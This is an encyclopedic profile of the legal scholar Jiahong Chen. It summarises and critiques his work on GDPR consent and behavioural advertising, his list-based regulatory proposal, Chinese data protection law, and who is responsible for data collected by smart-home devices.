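# Jiahong Chen: career and work on data protection and AI law

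## Education, posts and collaborators

Jiahong Chen is a legal scholar at the University of Sheffield, in England, who works on data protection, cybersecurity and the law of artificial intelligence. He became Senior Lecturer in Law in January 2026, after four and a half years there as a lecturer, according to the University of Sheffield's *Dr Jiahong Chen*. He leads the Sheffield Institute of Corporate and Commercial Law and the School of Law's work on equality, diversity and inclusion. He teaches Consumer Law and Contemporary Issues in Law and Justice to undergraduates, and Information Technology Law and Data Privacy and Governance to postgraduates.

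Most of his writing is about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the trouble lawyers have applying it to online advertising, internet-connected home devices and, more recently, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### From Beijing to Edinburgh

Chen earned an LLB and an LLM at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, then went to Edinburgh for a doctorate. His thesis, *Data Protection in the Age of Big Data* (Chen, 2018), was about online behavioural advertising, which targets people using records of what they do online, and argued that the GDPR's reliance on individual consent protects people too little. Judith Rauhofer and Robin Williams supervised the thesis, and Burkhard Schafer and Eleni Kosta examined it. He also spent two months at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, where Natali Helberger and Frederik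 Zuiderveen Borgesius were among those who commented on his work. Both have written on the relationship between consumer law and data protection law, the two subjects Chen now teaches.

While working on his thesis, Chen helped run SCRIPTed, an open-access journal of law, technology and society with ties to a research centre in Edinburgh's School of Law. He was its managing editor and Edward Dove its editor-in-chief when they introduced the December issue in *A Year of Change and Transition* (Dove and Chen, 2017). They had also signed the June editorial, *Editorial Introduction* (2017). Chen's own early pieces for the journal were mostly book reviews, plus a comment on the 2015 *Schrems* judgment, in which the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States.

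Chen wrote *The boundaries of legal personhood* (Chen and Burgess, 2019), on who or what can hold rights and duties in law, with Paul Burgess, who also holds an Edinburgh doctorate. According to Monash University's *New Book*, Burgess came to legal theory after careers in the fitness industry, the police, academic publishing and commercial litigation. He is now a senior lecturer at Monash, in Australia, and according to SMU's *Paul Burgess*, he researches how governments use AI in large-scale public decisions. His book *AI and the Rule of Law* is about how the rule of law, which has long guarded against arbitrary power, would have to change if AI exercised some of that power.

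### The law behind the work

The GDPR governs the use of personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). This includes names and addresses, and can include a log of a phone's movements if someone could reasonably work out whose phone it was.

Most duties fall on the data controller, whoever decides why and how personal data are used (in the statute, whoever "determines the purposes and means of the processing"). Parties who decide this together are joint controllers. A company that only handles data on a controller's instructions is a processor and has lighter duties.

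Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six legal grounds. The best known is consent. The others are a contract with the person, a legal duty, the need to save a life, a public task, and the controller's own "legitimate interests" where the person's interests do not outweigh them. For example, a shop that holds a customer's address to deliver a parcel is a controller, and its ground is the contract of sale. If the shop later wants to pass the address to an advertiser, the contract will not cover that, and it has to justify the new use separately. A controller must also collect no more data than the purpose needs, keep the data accurate, delete them in due course, and be able to demonstrate all this to a regulator. Under the household exemption, none of these rules bind a private individual engaged in purely personal or household activity.

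The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, the EU adopted it in April 2016, and it began to apply in May 2018, the year of Chen's thesis. Anyone writing a doctorate on European data protection in those years had a new text to study and almost no judgments about it. But the GDPR kept much of the older law, including the 1995 directive's unchanged definition of a controller, so scholars had to work out where earlier rulings still applied. Chen's publications follow these open questions fairly closely. They include a 2017 article on which country's law applies under the GDPR, 2020 articles on consent in health research and on citizen scientists who collect health data with mobile devices, and a 2021 article on when people have made their own sensitive data "manifestly public". The UK kept the GDPR in amended form after leaving the EU, so Chen could continue working on the subject in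 a British post.

### Nottingham and Sheffield

By January 2019 Chen was a research fellow at Horizon Digital Economy Research, a University of Nottingham institute that brings computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists. *The Right To Privacy (Article 8) and the Digital Revolution* (Chen, 2019), which Chen, McAuley and Koene submitted jointly as evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists that post and his project, Defence Against Dark Artefacts. Chen worked on the legal side of the project, whose engineers were building a system that watches traffic on a home network and flags a device that starts behaving oddly, for instance by sending data to an unexpected destination.

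Derek McAuley directed Horizon and led the project. McAuley had earlier worked there on projects about giving people control over their social media data and about bias in algorithms. At the 2018 Gikii conference, McAuley and Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle, had already given a talk on how the household exemption applies to connected devices, as McAuley recalls in *Smart homes, complex Data Protection?*. Chen and Lachlan Urquhart then joined them to write it up. Urquhart, of Edinburgh's School of Law, studies smart homes from legal and design perspectives in work such as *Domesticating data* (Urquhart, Goulden and colleagues, 2019).

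The result was *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* (Chen, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), an article by all four on how the law divides responsibility among the people and companies behind a home security system. *Comments on the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 07/2020* (McAuley, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) was the same four's response that October to draft guidance on who counts as a controller and who as a processor. The Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and its guidance shapes how they interpret the law. Chen and McAuley were also among the supervisors of Stanislaw Piasecki's Nottingham thesis on protecting children and other vulnerable people who use smart devices.

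Chen moved to Sheffield as a lecturer in June 2021. An earlier version of his University of Sheffield profile, from well before his promotion, lists him as departmental director for equality, diversity and inclusion and deputy director of the LLM programme. He now works on two funded projects alongside his teaching. He leads the Internet of Tactical Engagement, which studies what people think of data-driven public messages in smart homes. He is also a co-investigator and leads the legal strand on AdSoLve, a £3.5 million project on the limitations of large language models in medical and social settings.

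Zihao Li, a lecturer at the University of Glasgow with degrees in computer science and law, is a newer collaborator from Chen's move towards AI. Li's doctorate compared how EU and Chinese data protection law apply to online prices set by algorithms. The university's page *Dr Zihao Li* lists a 2024 response by Li, W. Yi and Chen to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on the accuracy of training data and outputs in generative AI. The three later wrote an article about accuracy and AI errors.

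### Borrowing from Europe: the article on China

Wenlong Li, Chen's co-author on Chinese law, was one of the doctoral colleagues Chen thanked in his thesis. Li has a similar background to Chen's, having studied at the same Beijing university, finished an Edinburgh doctorate in 2019 and served as an editor of SCRIPTed. After his doctorate, he held research posts at Alibaba and at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He was at ByteDance when his article with Chen appeared in June 2024, though the article listed his affiliation with an Edinburgh research centre. Since November 2024 he has taught at Aston University in Birmingham, and he works on AI regulation and data protection.

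Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels effect to gravity assists*, ask why China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 looks so much like the GDPR. One existing explanation is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world. In its *de facto* form, foreign companies follow EU rules in their own business even though their home law stays the same. In its *de jure* form, foreign governments rewrite their laws on the EU's model. Bradford gives three reasons why a government might do this with data protection: it wants data to flow freely from the EU, its big companies already comply, or it regards the GDPR as the gold standard.

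Li and Chen doubt that any of the three fits China. Free flow of data depends on an "adequacy decision", a formal EU finding that a country protects data well enough, and the EU's court examines government access to data when it reviews such decisions. They call an adequacy decision for China unrealistic given the scale of state surveillance there. They also find the commercial motive weak, citing Eurostat figures for 2021 in which the EU has a surplus of €2.7 million in information services trade with China, against a deficit of €563.6 million with the United States. They doubt the role of corporate pressure because Google and Facebook had left the Chinese market and the state tightly controls its own technology companies. Admiration for the GDPR is hard to reconcile with "cyber sovereignty", China's doctrine that a state should run its own digital realm free of outside influence.

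Li and Chen take their alternative from spaceflight. In a gravity assist, a spacecraft swings past a planet to gain speed or change course, then continues elsewhere. They argue that China approached the GDPR in the same way, to gain momentum. In their account, a country's data law first moves among several domestic and foreign "sources of gravity". Lawmakers then borrow from a powerful foreign model to pass a law faster and with more legitimacy, which Li and Chen call "strategic acceleration". Later, a different set of goals takes permanent hold of the law, as a planet captures an asteroid. They expect cyber sovereignty to do this in China.

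The history supports the domestic part well. For about two decades until 2009, Chinese civil law protected privacy only where a claimant could show damage to reputation. Amendments in 2009 and 2015 made some trading in personal information a crime. A 2012 decision by the national legislature's standing committee led to consent rules in consumer law, and the Cybersecurity Law followed in 2016, when observers had expected a general data protection law. Meanwhile, legal scholars drafted bills. Hanhua Zhou led the first, which a state office commissioned in 2005 and already mirrored parts of the EU's 1995 directive.

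The best evidence that the Chinese law borrowed from the GDPR is a clause about foreign companies. The GDPR applies to businesses outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people inside it or monitor their behaviour there, and the Chinese law applies to businesses abroad on nearly the same terms. The European wording dates from the Commission's 2012 proposal and the Chinese wording from a 2020 draft. Li and Chen found nothing like it in earlier Chinese legislation. They acknowledge that shared principles such as accuracy and purpose limitation are weaker evidence, because these go back to international texts of 1980 and 1981.

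Few people dispute that the Chinese law borrows from the GDPR. IPS Journal's *A Chinese law made in Europe* quotes Han Xinhua, a Chinese law professor, who calls the law "inspired very much by GDPR". Even Guarini Global's *China's Influence in Global Data Governance Explained*, which introduces a "Beijing Effect" of Chinese influence on other countries' data governance, treats the draft law as following the European lead.

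EU and Chinese law differ mostly in who enforces them and what data may leave the country. EU law guarantees the independence of data protection authorities. China's lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is the same organisation as an office of the Communist Party. To send personal data abroad under Chinese law, a company generally needs a security assessment, a certificate or a standard contract on the Administration's terms, and an individual's consent cannot replace these. The South China Morning Post's *China's privacy law borrows a page from Europe's GDPR* had noted the same emphasis on keeping data within the country.

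Li and Chen's argument displaces the Brussels effect less than their title suggests. Before the law passed, Bradford had already warned that EU-style rules on paper in China need not mean EU-style practice. Li and Chen's statements about motive are also in tension. They describe the GDPR's normative appeal as an "especially weak" explanation for China, then write that the European model prevailed primarily for its "ideational power or regulatory capacity". Ideational power is Bradford's third reason. The two statements may be compatible if Chinese lawmakers used the GDPR's prestige without sharing its ideals, but showing that would take evidence of the drafters' intentions, and Li and Chen acknowledge that public access to the legislative documents is restricted.

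The asteroid is the most speculative part. In March 2024 China relaxed some of its rules on sending data abroad, which looks like a step towards Europe. Li and Chen read it as selective alignment that suits China's wider diplomacy and its need for economic recovery after the pandemic. They may be right, but if tightening and loosening the rules both count as capture by national strategy, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Enforcement would be a better test, but there was little of it in 2024. Li and Chen could point to only one major fine, about $1.2 billion against the ride-hailing company Didi, and it rested only partly on the new law.

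## Consent and lists of permitted and forbidden data uses

Chen's longest work, his 2021 book *Regulating Online Behavioural Advertising Through Data Protection Law*, makes much the same argument as his thesis. Both criticise the GDPR for its necessity test and its reliance on consent. Chen proposes a list-based approach, which treats the law as lists of permitted, forbidden and conditionally permitted data uses, and then adds to those lists.

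### How the advertising works

Chen divides online advertising into tracking, profiling and targeting. Tracking depends mostly on cookies, short identifiers that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads on the next visit. A site can read only its own cookies, so a recipe site cannot see what its visitors do on a film site. Advertising networks get around this by having both sites embed a hidden file. When the browser fetches the file, the network reads its own cookie and learns that the same person looked at pasta recipes and then at comedies. Companies also match their separate identifiers for the same person, which lets them combine and sell profiles.

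Profiling turns these records into guesses about the person. Chen's example is a Google patent in which a visit to a sports page raises the visitor's score for sports. The size of the increase depends partly on whether the person viewed, clicked or bought. A second module estimates things like age, income and household size.

Targeting often happens by auction while the page loads. The network sends possible advertisers the page address and the visitor's location, age bracket and interests, and they bid for the space. Advertisers that lose the auction also receive this data. In Google's system, they had a tenth of a second to bid.

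### What the industry claims for it

Advertisers say that people prefer relevant ads, but polls on the question conflict. In a 2013 poll commissioned by an industry body, 40.5% of Americans wanted ads matching their interests and 16.1% wanted random ones. In a 2009 telephone survey led by the communication scholar Joseph Turow, 66% did not want tailored ads. Chen attributes much of the difference to wording, since people like the word "relevant" but dislike "tracking". He also thinks the polls matter little, because even if most people liked tailored ads, that would not justify imposing them on everyone else.

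He accepts that advertising pays for services people value, but thinks industry studies exaggerate that value. One study put it at £28 per person for 2014, when Facebook earned only about £8.90 from each European user. But both figures could be right, because a service can be worth far more to its users than advertisers will pay to reach them. The Facebook figure does suggest that a version without ads need not cost much.

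Chen's argument about jobs is stronger. A 2012 American study attributed 5.1 million jobs to the "advertising-supported Internet ecosystem" without showing how much of that ecosystem advertising funds. It also did not account for the possibility that websites would find other income or sell ads that do not depend on tracking. Chen concludes that free content and a contribution to the digital economy are real but overstated benefits, and that claims about innovation and democracy mostly fail.

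### "Consent + necessity 2.0"

Chen describes the GDPR's model as one of consent and lists of permitted and forbidden data uses. The 1995 directive already relied on consent and necessity, and the GDPR tightened both. Consent must now be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a banner announcing that continued use of a site means agreement is no longer enough. The other five legal grounds all require the data use to be necessary for a particular purpose. Even with consent, a controller may use only the data its purpose requires. Chen reads these rules as making the industry's usual practices in 2018 unlawful. He argues that even full compliance would leave people poorly protected, and he makes this argument separately for people as autonomous persons, as consumers and as citizens.

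Behavioural advertising threatens autonomy because companies can use profiles to steer people's decisions, and because people who feel watched hold back. Chen follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that accepting an authority can increase a person's control over their life, so he does not think autonomy requires people to make every decision themselves. For example, people read the deed when they transfer a house but ignore the small print on a parcel receipt, trusting consumer law to exclude anything outrageous. Consent under the GDPR does not let people save their attention for serious decisions in this way. Chen calls it "flat", because a trivial request looks the same as a grave one, and "rigid", because in practice people can only accept or reject a whole package. Someone might be willing to let a shop remember their purchases but not to let an advertising network track them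 across the web, yet they can rarely make that choice. The necessity test is also flat, and may block a harmless bargain that the person wants.

The problem for consumers is a lack of alternatives. A dominant service may have no serious rival, a problem Chen mostly leaves to competition law. Where rivals exist, they may all rely on the same kind of advertising or belong to the same advertising network, so switching changes little. Article 7(4) of the GDPR casts doubt on consent if a service demands it for data uses the service does not need. A website funded by advertising does not technically need to use data for advertising, but it may need to financially, and the GDPR does not settle which kind of need counts.

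The danger for citizens is political targeting. The GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing political opinions, but a campaign can tailor its messages using only data on voters' neighbourhoods and shopping habits. Chen therefore wants the law to focus more on the purpose of a data use than on the type of data. In March 2018 the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested Facebook users' data, and much of the outcry was about the lack of consent. Chen asks whether consent would have made it acceptable. He says individuals arguably have no moral right to agree to something that erodes democracy for everyone. The necessity test does not help either, because it takes the purpose as given.

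The argument about citizens is the strongest of the three because better consent forms could not answer it, but rigidity is partly a design fault. Chen mentions companies that already offered "privacy dashboards" with finer settings, which suggests that consent under the GDPR can be more flexible than his label implies.

Chen returned to consent after his thesis. In November 2019 the parliamentary committee to which he and colleagues had submitted the Horizon evidence concluded that the consent model was broken, because people cannot understand what they are agreeing to and often lose the service if they refuse. In 2020 Chen and Edward Dove examined whether consent deserves priority in health research. Chen had already warned in his thesis against applying its conclusions directly to medicine, where the public interest is a much stronger reason to use data than in advertising.

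### The lists already in the GDPR

The proposal starts by describing the permissions in EU law as an existing whitelist, because the law forbids the use of personal data unless a rule permits it. Chen includes the six legal grounds in Article 6, the narrower set in Article 9 for sensitive data (such as data about health or religion), and the household exemption.

The blacklist consists of rules that forbid a data use even when it has a legal ground, and Chen identifies three layers of them. The most general layer is the data protection principles, such as fairness, which consent cannot waive. The second layer restricts particular operations whatever their ground. Article 22, for example, allows significant, fully automated decisions about a person only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and even then the person can usually demand human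 intervention. The narrowest layer attaches conditions to a single ground, as Article 7(4) does to consent.

Once the law is seen as lists of permitted and forbidden uses, adding an entry is a smaller change. EU consumer law already has an explicit list, in an annex to a 2005 directive, of commercial practices that are always unfair. Chen's example for the whitelist is cookies that only count a site's visitors, which are useful and low-risk but which few people would bother to approve. He sees no interest in online marketing compelling enough to override an individual's refusal.

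For the blacklist, he thinks new principles would be too broad and blanket bans might prohibit legitimate uses. The practical course is to rule out particular legal grounds for particular uses. Article 9 already lets EU and national lawmakers do this for explicit consent to the use of sensitive data, though national governments have rarely done so. They cannot change the legal grounds for using ordinary data, but regulators can publish opinions on which uses they consider unfair.

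Chen suggests several data uses that could be blacklisted. One is advertising based on sensitive data, and he cites the dating app Grindr, which had shared users' HIV status with other companies. Another is reading people's emotions to sell to them. He also worries about insurers that offer discounts in return for social media data. Once enough customers consent, the insurer can refuse to quote for those who don't, leaving them with less choice.

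### Greylists

A greylist covers data uses that people may consent to only in a prescribed way. Chen sketches a scheme with three greylists. For uses on the lightest list, companies could proceed after informing people, unless those people opt out. Uses on the middle list would require people to opt in, with a standard icon showing what is at stake, and companies could not make the service conditional on consent. The darkest list would add a warning and a second confirmation. One form of consent would be the default for unlisted uses.

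The idea draws on Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudges", ways of arranging a choice that influence people without forcing them. Chen wants to influence companies as well. He argues that a company that counts its website's visitors without consent is already breaking the law, so it has little reason to avoid more intrusive tracking. If the law regulated harmless cookies more lightly, companies would have a reason to prefer them.

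Suppose a recipe site lets an advertising network set a cookie and auction the ad space beside each recipe. Under Article 6, the site cannot easily rely on a contract with the reader, because it can supply a recipe without holding an auction. Chen doubts that legitimate interests would work either, which leaves consent. If the site turns away readers who refuse, their consent is suspect under Article 7(4). If the recipes are for diabetics, the resulting profile may reveal a health condition, and Article 9 requires explicit consent. Article 22 probably does not apply, since showing someone an ad for saucepans is hardly a significant decision, but it could apply if an insurer used the same profile to set premiums automatically.

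Chen does not give full lists, but his remarks on cookies suggest where most of these uses would fall. The recipe site could count its visitors freely. It could also choose ads based on what a reader did on that site alone, provided it used no sensitive data and the reader had not opted out. The ad network's cookie and the auction would require an opt-in, and readers who refused could still see the recipes. The diabetes profile would be blacklisted, so even consent could not make it lawful. A political party's bid for the ad space might also be blacklisted, unless lawmakers preferred to put it on the darkest greylist. Readers would see fewer consent requests, and a warning would signal a real risk.

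### Objections

The obvious objection to these lists is that they are paternalistic. Consent lets people act on their own values, which a regulator does not know, and some adults may be happy to trade health data for a cheaper service. Chen concedes that overriding their choices requires a compelling case, and that any ban must be proportionate under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He defends greylists by arguing that someone always arranges the choice, and if the law doesn't, the company will. That argument works for greylists but cannot justify a ban. To justify one, he has to show harm to others or a severe imbalance of power, which is easier when insurers or political campaigns use the data than when an adult's decision affects nobody else.

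Lists also go out of date quickly. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops has argued that data protection law should become simpler, focus on its principles and leave more specific rules to other areas of law. Chen answers that the principles would stay in place to catch whatever the lists miss, and that regulators could keep the lists up to date. He is less clear about how precise the lists should be. He prefers them to case-by-case judgement partly because they give companies legal certainty, but he also says that the incentives need "a degree of uncertainty" about each list's scope. In the recipe example, someone still has to decide whether an interest in low-salt cooking reveals a heart condition, and a company in doubt will probably argue for the least restrictive list it can.

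Websites that lose advertising income may start charging or close. Chen suggests that the law could require services to offer a paid version without tracking, but admits that this risks limiting privacy to those who can afford it. He proposes banning the riskiest data uses outright, or at least never letting a service depend on them. He cites estimates that publishers received only about 40% of online advertising spending, with intermediaries taking the rest. Simpler advertising might therefore cost publishers less than one would expect from total spending, but Chen does not establish this in the thesis.

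The book's three published endorsements are warm, though two come from people who had worked with Chen. Eleni Kosta, who called the book "a must read", had examined the thesis, and Lilian Edwards had written with him on smart homes. The third, Perry Keller of King's College London, found the case for lists convincing. The European Data Protection Law Review published a three-page review of the book, *Book Review* (2024).

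Keller's own research supports part of the argument. His report *After Third Party Cookies*, funded by the UK's data protection regulator, compares the UK, the EU, the United States and China. All four rely on notice and consent, and he doubts that managing consent screens will work in the long run. He expects rules based on harm to supplement consent, not replace it. But he also says one-click refusal played a major part in the decline of real-time auctions. This suggests that consent can still hurt the industry when refusing is easy, which supports both the defenders of consent and Chen's claim that the design of a choice matters.

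### Comparison with later law

Lawmakers have since adopted several rules that resemble Chen's lists. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, and from showing profiled ads to users they know to be children. Both bans apply even when users consent, so they are blacklist entries in Chen's sense, and the first is close to one he suggested. They are narrower than his, however, because the Act defines "online platforms" as services that publish what users post, such as social networks and marketplaces. An ordinary recipe site is not covered.

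A 2024 EU regulation on political advertising is close to a dark greylist. Anyone who uses personal data to target political ads online needs explicit consent given separately for that purpose, and may not profile people using sensitive data at all. The rule depends on the purpose of the data use, as Chen had wanted.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lengthened the UK's whitelist by creating "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime, responding to emergencies and safeguarding vulnerable people, for which a controller no longer has to weigh its interests against the individual's. Ministers can add to the list, which does not include advertising. The Act also lets websites use cookies to gather statistics on how they are used if they inform visitors and let them object, an arrangement almost identical to Chen's lightest greylist.

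EU cookie law has moved more slowly. In 2025 the European Commission gave up on the ePrivacy Regulation, which was already under debate when Chen wrote his thesis. That November it proposed new cookie rules within the GDPR, with a short list of purposes that need no consent, including measuring a site's own audience. For other purposes, websites would have to let people refuse with one click, wait six months before asking again and respect choices people set in their browsers.

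None of this shows that Chen influenced the drafters. Consumer law had used blacklists for years, and EU regulators were discussing an exception for audience measurement as early as 2012. The new laws suggest that lists are workable in this field. But the EU put its advertising bans in laws on platforms and political campaigns and did not change the GDPR's own legal grounds. That approach is closer to Koops's advice than to Chen's.

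## Who answers for data in a smart home

A company has to answer for an advertising network's misuse of personal data, but a householder may have to answer for misuse of data from a connected doorbell. The doorbell films visitors and passers-by and may pick up their conversations. The householder chose the doorbell and where to point it, but the manufacturer decided what it can record and where the recordings go. A smart speaker raises the same problem indoors, for guests, children and partners.

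In *On the Principle of Accountability*, Urquhart and Chen (2020) imagine the disputes this could cause. A teenager asks his father to erase compromising footage from the family's camera. A grandfather who lives with his adult children asks his daughter what the smart fridge has recorded about his diet. They admit such requests may seem far-fetched, but in 2020 a Dutch court applied the GDPR to a grandmother's family photos on Facebook and ordered her to delete them.

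### All or nothing

The accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate compliance. Urquhart and Chen read it together with Article 24 and conclude that this duty arguably extends to the whole GDPR. The GDPR does not specify to whom controllers must demonstrate compliance, or how. Companies write policies, train staff and appoint data protection officers, but families have no equivalent. Urquhart and Chen ask whether one spouse is supposed to audit the other's password.

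Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree openly on who does what, but a person whose data they hold can exercise their rights against any of them. The household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) frees the individual from every duty but never protects a manufacturer, even when the customer's use is entirely domestic.

A householder who counts as a controller has either the full set of duties or none. Chen and colleagues call this an "all-or-nothing mechanism", and they argue that the EU's Court of Justice has been pushing householders towards the full set.

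### How the court moved the boundaries

In *Google Spain* (2014), the court held that Google was a controller of the personal data on the web pages its search engine indexed. It said "controller" had to be defined broadly to give people "effective and complete protection". In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), it made the administrator of a Facebook fan page a joint controller with Facebook, because setting up the page let Facebook place cookies on visitors' devices and the administrator could influence which statistics Facebook compiled. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), it held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller of the notes its members took while preaching door to door. The community organised and encouraged the preaching, and that was enough even if it gave no written instructions and never saw the notes.

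*Fashion ID* (2019) matters most for smart homes. An online shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site, which made visitors' browsers send data to Facebook. The court held that the shop and Facebook jointly controlled the collection and transmission of that data. The shop, not Facebook, had to inform visitors and obtain any consent needed.

European regulators had mostly expected joint controllers to have some agreement. Chen and colleagues argue that after these rulings, a technical set-up can be enough to create joint control. They see little technical difference between embedding a "Like" button and running a smart device that sends data to its maker. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the purpose of the processing. The court relied on the button serving the economic interests of both the shop and Facebook, whereas someone who buys a doorbell camera to deter burglars gains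 nothing from the manufacturer's other uses of the footage.

Meanwhile, the court narrowed the household exemption. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that using a security camera on a family home was not a purely household activity when the camera also filmed a public space, although it accepted that the owner might have a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. *Jehovan todistajat* confirmed that an activity loses the exemption when it extends into public space or opens the data to an unrestricted number of people. Urquhart and Chen also cite *M5A-ScaraA* (2019), in which the court expected the operator of cameras in the shared parts of an apartment building to consider filming only at night or blocking out some areas. That case is less relevant to householders, since an owners' association ran the cameras and the exemption covers only individuals.

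Chen and colleagues point out that the court had never accepted a claim to the exemption, and *Home is where the heart is* (2023) also describes the court's reading as very narrow. But Chen and colleagues go beyond the rulings when they say that collecting data from outside the family is enough to lose the exemption. *Ryneš* was about public space, and they acknowledge that the court had not ruled on a camera pointed only indoors. Overnight guests are a harder case than pedestrians, and De Conca (2020) examines guests in *Between a rock and a hard place*, an article on smart speakers. She finds that the court's definition of joint control could apply very broadly, but prefers an interpretation that exempts the speakers' owners.

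### Domestic data controllers

Urquhart and Chen call an individual who handles personal data with a connected device at home a "domestic data controller", a term they take from the earlier *Domesticating data*. The label applies whether or not the exemption protects that person. If the use is purely domestic, nobody has to demonstrate compliance unless a company shares control of the data, in which case only the company must. If the use is not purely domestic, the householder is accountable, either alone or jointly with the company.

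Even when a homeowner is exempt, it can be unclear whether anyone else must tell guests about data collection. Suppose a homeowner puts a smart thermostat in a guest room, and its readings go to the manufacturer's server, where only the homeowner can see them. If the homeowner is exempt, the duty to inform the guest may pass to the manufacturer, or nobody may have it. Urquhart and Chen consider both interpretations valid and want regulators or courts to choose between them.

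Chen and colleagues examined older official documents to find out why lawmakers exempted households. Swedish lawmakers did so in 1982 because they could not regulate every private note, letter and address list. In its 1990 proposal, the European Commission said that private uses such as an electronic diary were unlikely to invade anyone's privacy. A draft recital also treated purely personal files as part of their owner's right to privacy. The article draws three reasons from these documents and a later Council of Europe text: applying the law at home would be unfair to the householder, unnecessary for others and invasive. *Home is where the heart is* gives a less confident account of the history, describing conflicting views during the drafting of the 1995 directive and calling the reasons for the final wording "unclear and difficult to grasp".

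The three reasons do not always apply together in a smart home. It may still be unfair to burden a householder even when the risk to a neighbour is no longer trivial. Chen and colleagues worry most about tools meant to improve privacy and security, such as Databox, a system for storing and analysing personal data at home instead of in the cloud, and the network monitor from Chen's Nottingham project. A monitor of this kind may log a visitor's phone when it comes within range. Someone who installs one to protect the household and its guests could then become a joint controller. That prospect might deter people from installing one, in which case data protection law would have made their homes less private and less secure.

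Fear of the GDPR could plausibly stop people from buying or using such tools, but the article gives no evidence that it does. Most householders have probably never considered that they might be controllers. Developers are more likely to get legal advice, so they may be more likely to be deterred. *Exploring the limits of joint control* later examined the same concern about unfair burdens in COVID-19 contact tracing, comparing centralised and decentralised app designs.

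### Dividing the duties

Chen and colleagues would match duties to the kind of control each party has. In their scheme:

- the developer of a system has "schematic control" over how its parts share data;
- the device manufacturer has "input control" over what the device collects;
- the developer of an app or driver has "interpretative control" over how the system turns data into decisions;
- the householder has "operational control" over which functions are switched on.

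The manufacturer should then avoid collecting too much, and the householder should not use the system to spy on the neighbours.

The court had already said that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, but it described the differences as ones of stage and degree. Chen and colleagues object that this helps to divide compensation after something goes wrong, but not to decide who must put up a notice beforehand. The agreement that Article 26 requires is also unrealistic when the parties have never dealt with each other, as in open-source projects. Article 23 allows national laws to restrict some of the rights people have against householders, but countries might then adopt different rules. Chen and colleagues present their four kinds of control as a preliminary scheme, and it does not yet cover cases where two parties could each have prevented the same harm.

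Urquhart and Chen propose more practical remedies, asking vendors to build in security tools that ordinary people can use and accounts that suit households that share a device. They draw on research into how people use such devices, including proposals for guest access, physical switches and indicators that show when a device is recording. A householder could demonstrate accountability simply by using a good network monitor. Horizon Digital Economy Research (2020) likewise asked, in its comments on the draft European guidelines on controllers, how vendors should help domestic data controllers meet their duties.

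Accountability is difficult partly because it requires continuing attention. A study that Urquhart and Chen cite found that people want detailed information when they first set up a smart home, but after some years want to hear only about faults and maintenance.

### The doorbell in court

A smart doorbell might film the householder's front step and the pavement beyond it, and upload each clip to the manufacturer's cloud. A recognisable neighbour's image is personal data. The householder is a controller because he chose to film the street and decided the purpose. After *Fashion ID*, the manufacturer may be a joint controller of the collection, especially if it uses the clips for its own purposes. If it only stores them on the householder's instructions, it is more likely to be a processor.

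Because the camera covers the pavement, the householder can't rely on the household exemption under *Ryneš*. He needs a legal ground for filming, probably his legitimate interest in security. He also has to tell people about the filming, record no more than he needs and respond if the neighbour asks for her footage. If the manufacturer is a joint controller, the neighbour can ask the manufacturer instead, and the householder and manufacturer should have agreed on who handles such requests. In practice, a customer can hardly negotiate that with a large technology company. Pointing the camera only at his own step would strengthen the householder's claim to the exemption.

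The County Court at Oxford considered similar facts in *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021). A householder had installed a Ring doorbell, a camera on his shed and another on a neighbouring house, overlooking a shared driveway. Another neighbour sued him for harassment, nuisance and breach of data protection law. Nobody disputed that he was a controller. He said the UK regulator had told him that he could not register as one because his home was a domestic dwelling. The judge did not believe him and called the supposed advice "patently wrong". Law Gazette explains the result on the basis that a camera filming beyond the property's boundary falls outside the exemption.

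The judge ruled that the doorbell's video recording was lawful. It would usually catch the neighbour only in passing on a public street, and the owner's interest in protecting his home outweighed her interest in avoiding that. The driveway camera was unlawful because it filmed her side gate, garden and parking spaces but none of his property. He also breached the duty to be fair and transparent by misleading her about what the cameras recorded.

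A witness who tested a doorbell of the same kind found that it reliably picked up speech from about 68 feet away, although at its lowest sensitivity it reliably switched on only when someone passed within about 17 feet. The judge found that the householder's doorbell could record conversations at the neighbour's front door, which was far more than security required, and held the audio recording unlawful. The harassment claim also succeeded, but the nuisance claim failed.

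The audio ruling closely fits Chen and colleagues' argument. Users could not turn the sound off at the relevant time, and a software update made this possible only in 2020. The householder was thus liable for a feature that the manufacturer had designed, while the judgment's data protection reasoning does not address the manufacturer's responsibility. The householder could have chosen another product, but he could not control the distance from which this one picked up sound.

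The rest of the case helps them less. He did not need a compliance department to point the cameras elsewhere and tell his neighbour the truth. A householder can easily meet some GDPR duties, and these were the ones that protected the neighbour from the driveway camera. A county court's decision does not bind other courts, although Saunders' *GDPR vs Ring Doorbells* (2022) calls the dispute a landmark.

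### Neighbours, guests and partners

The case also shows the danger of a wide exemption. If the GDPR did not apply to householders, the neighbour would have had to rely on other laws, and a single badly aimed camera may not amount to harassment, which requires conduct on at least two occasions. Urquhart and Chen acknowledge that the exemption could leave a "regulatory vacuum" for the people a device records.

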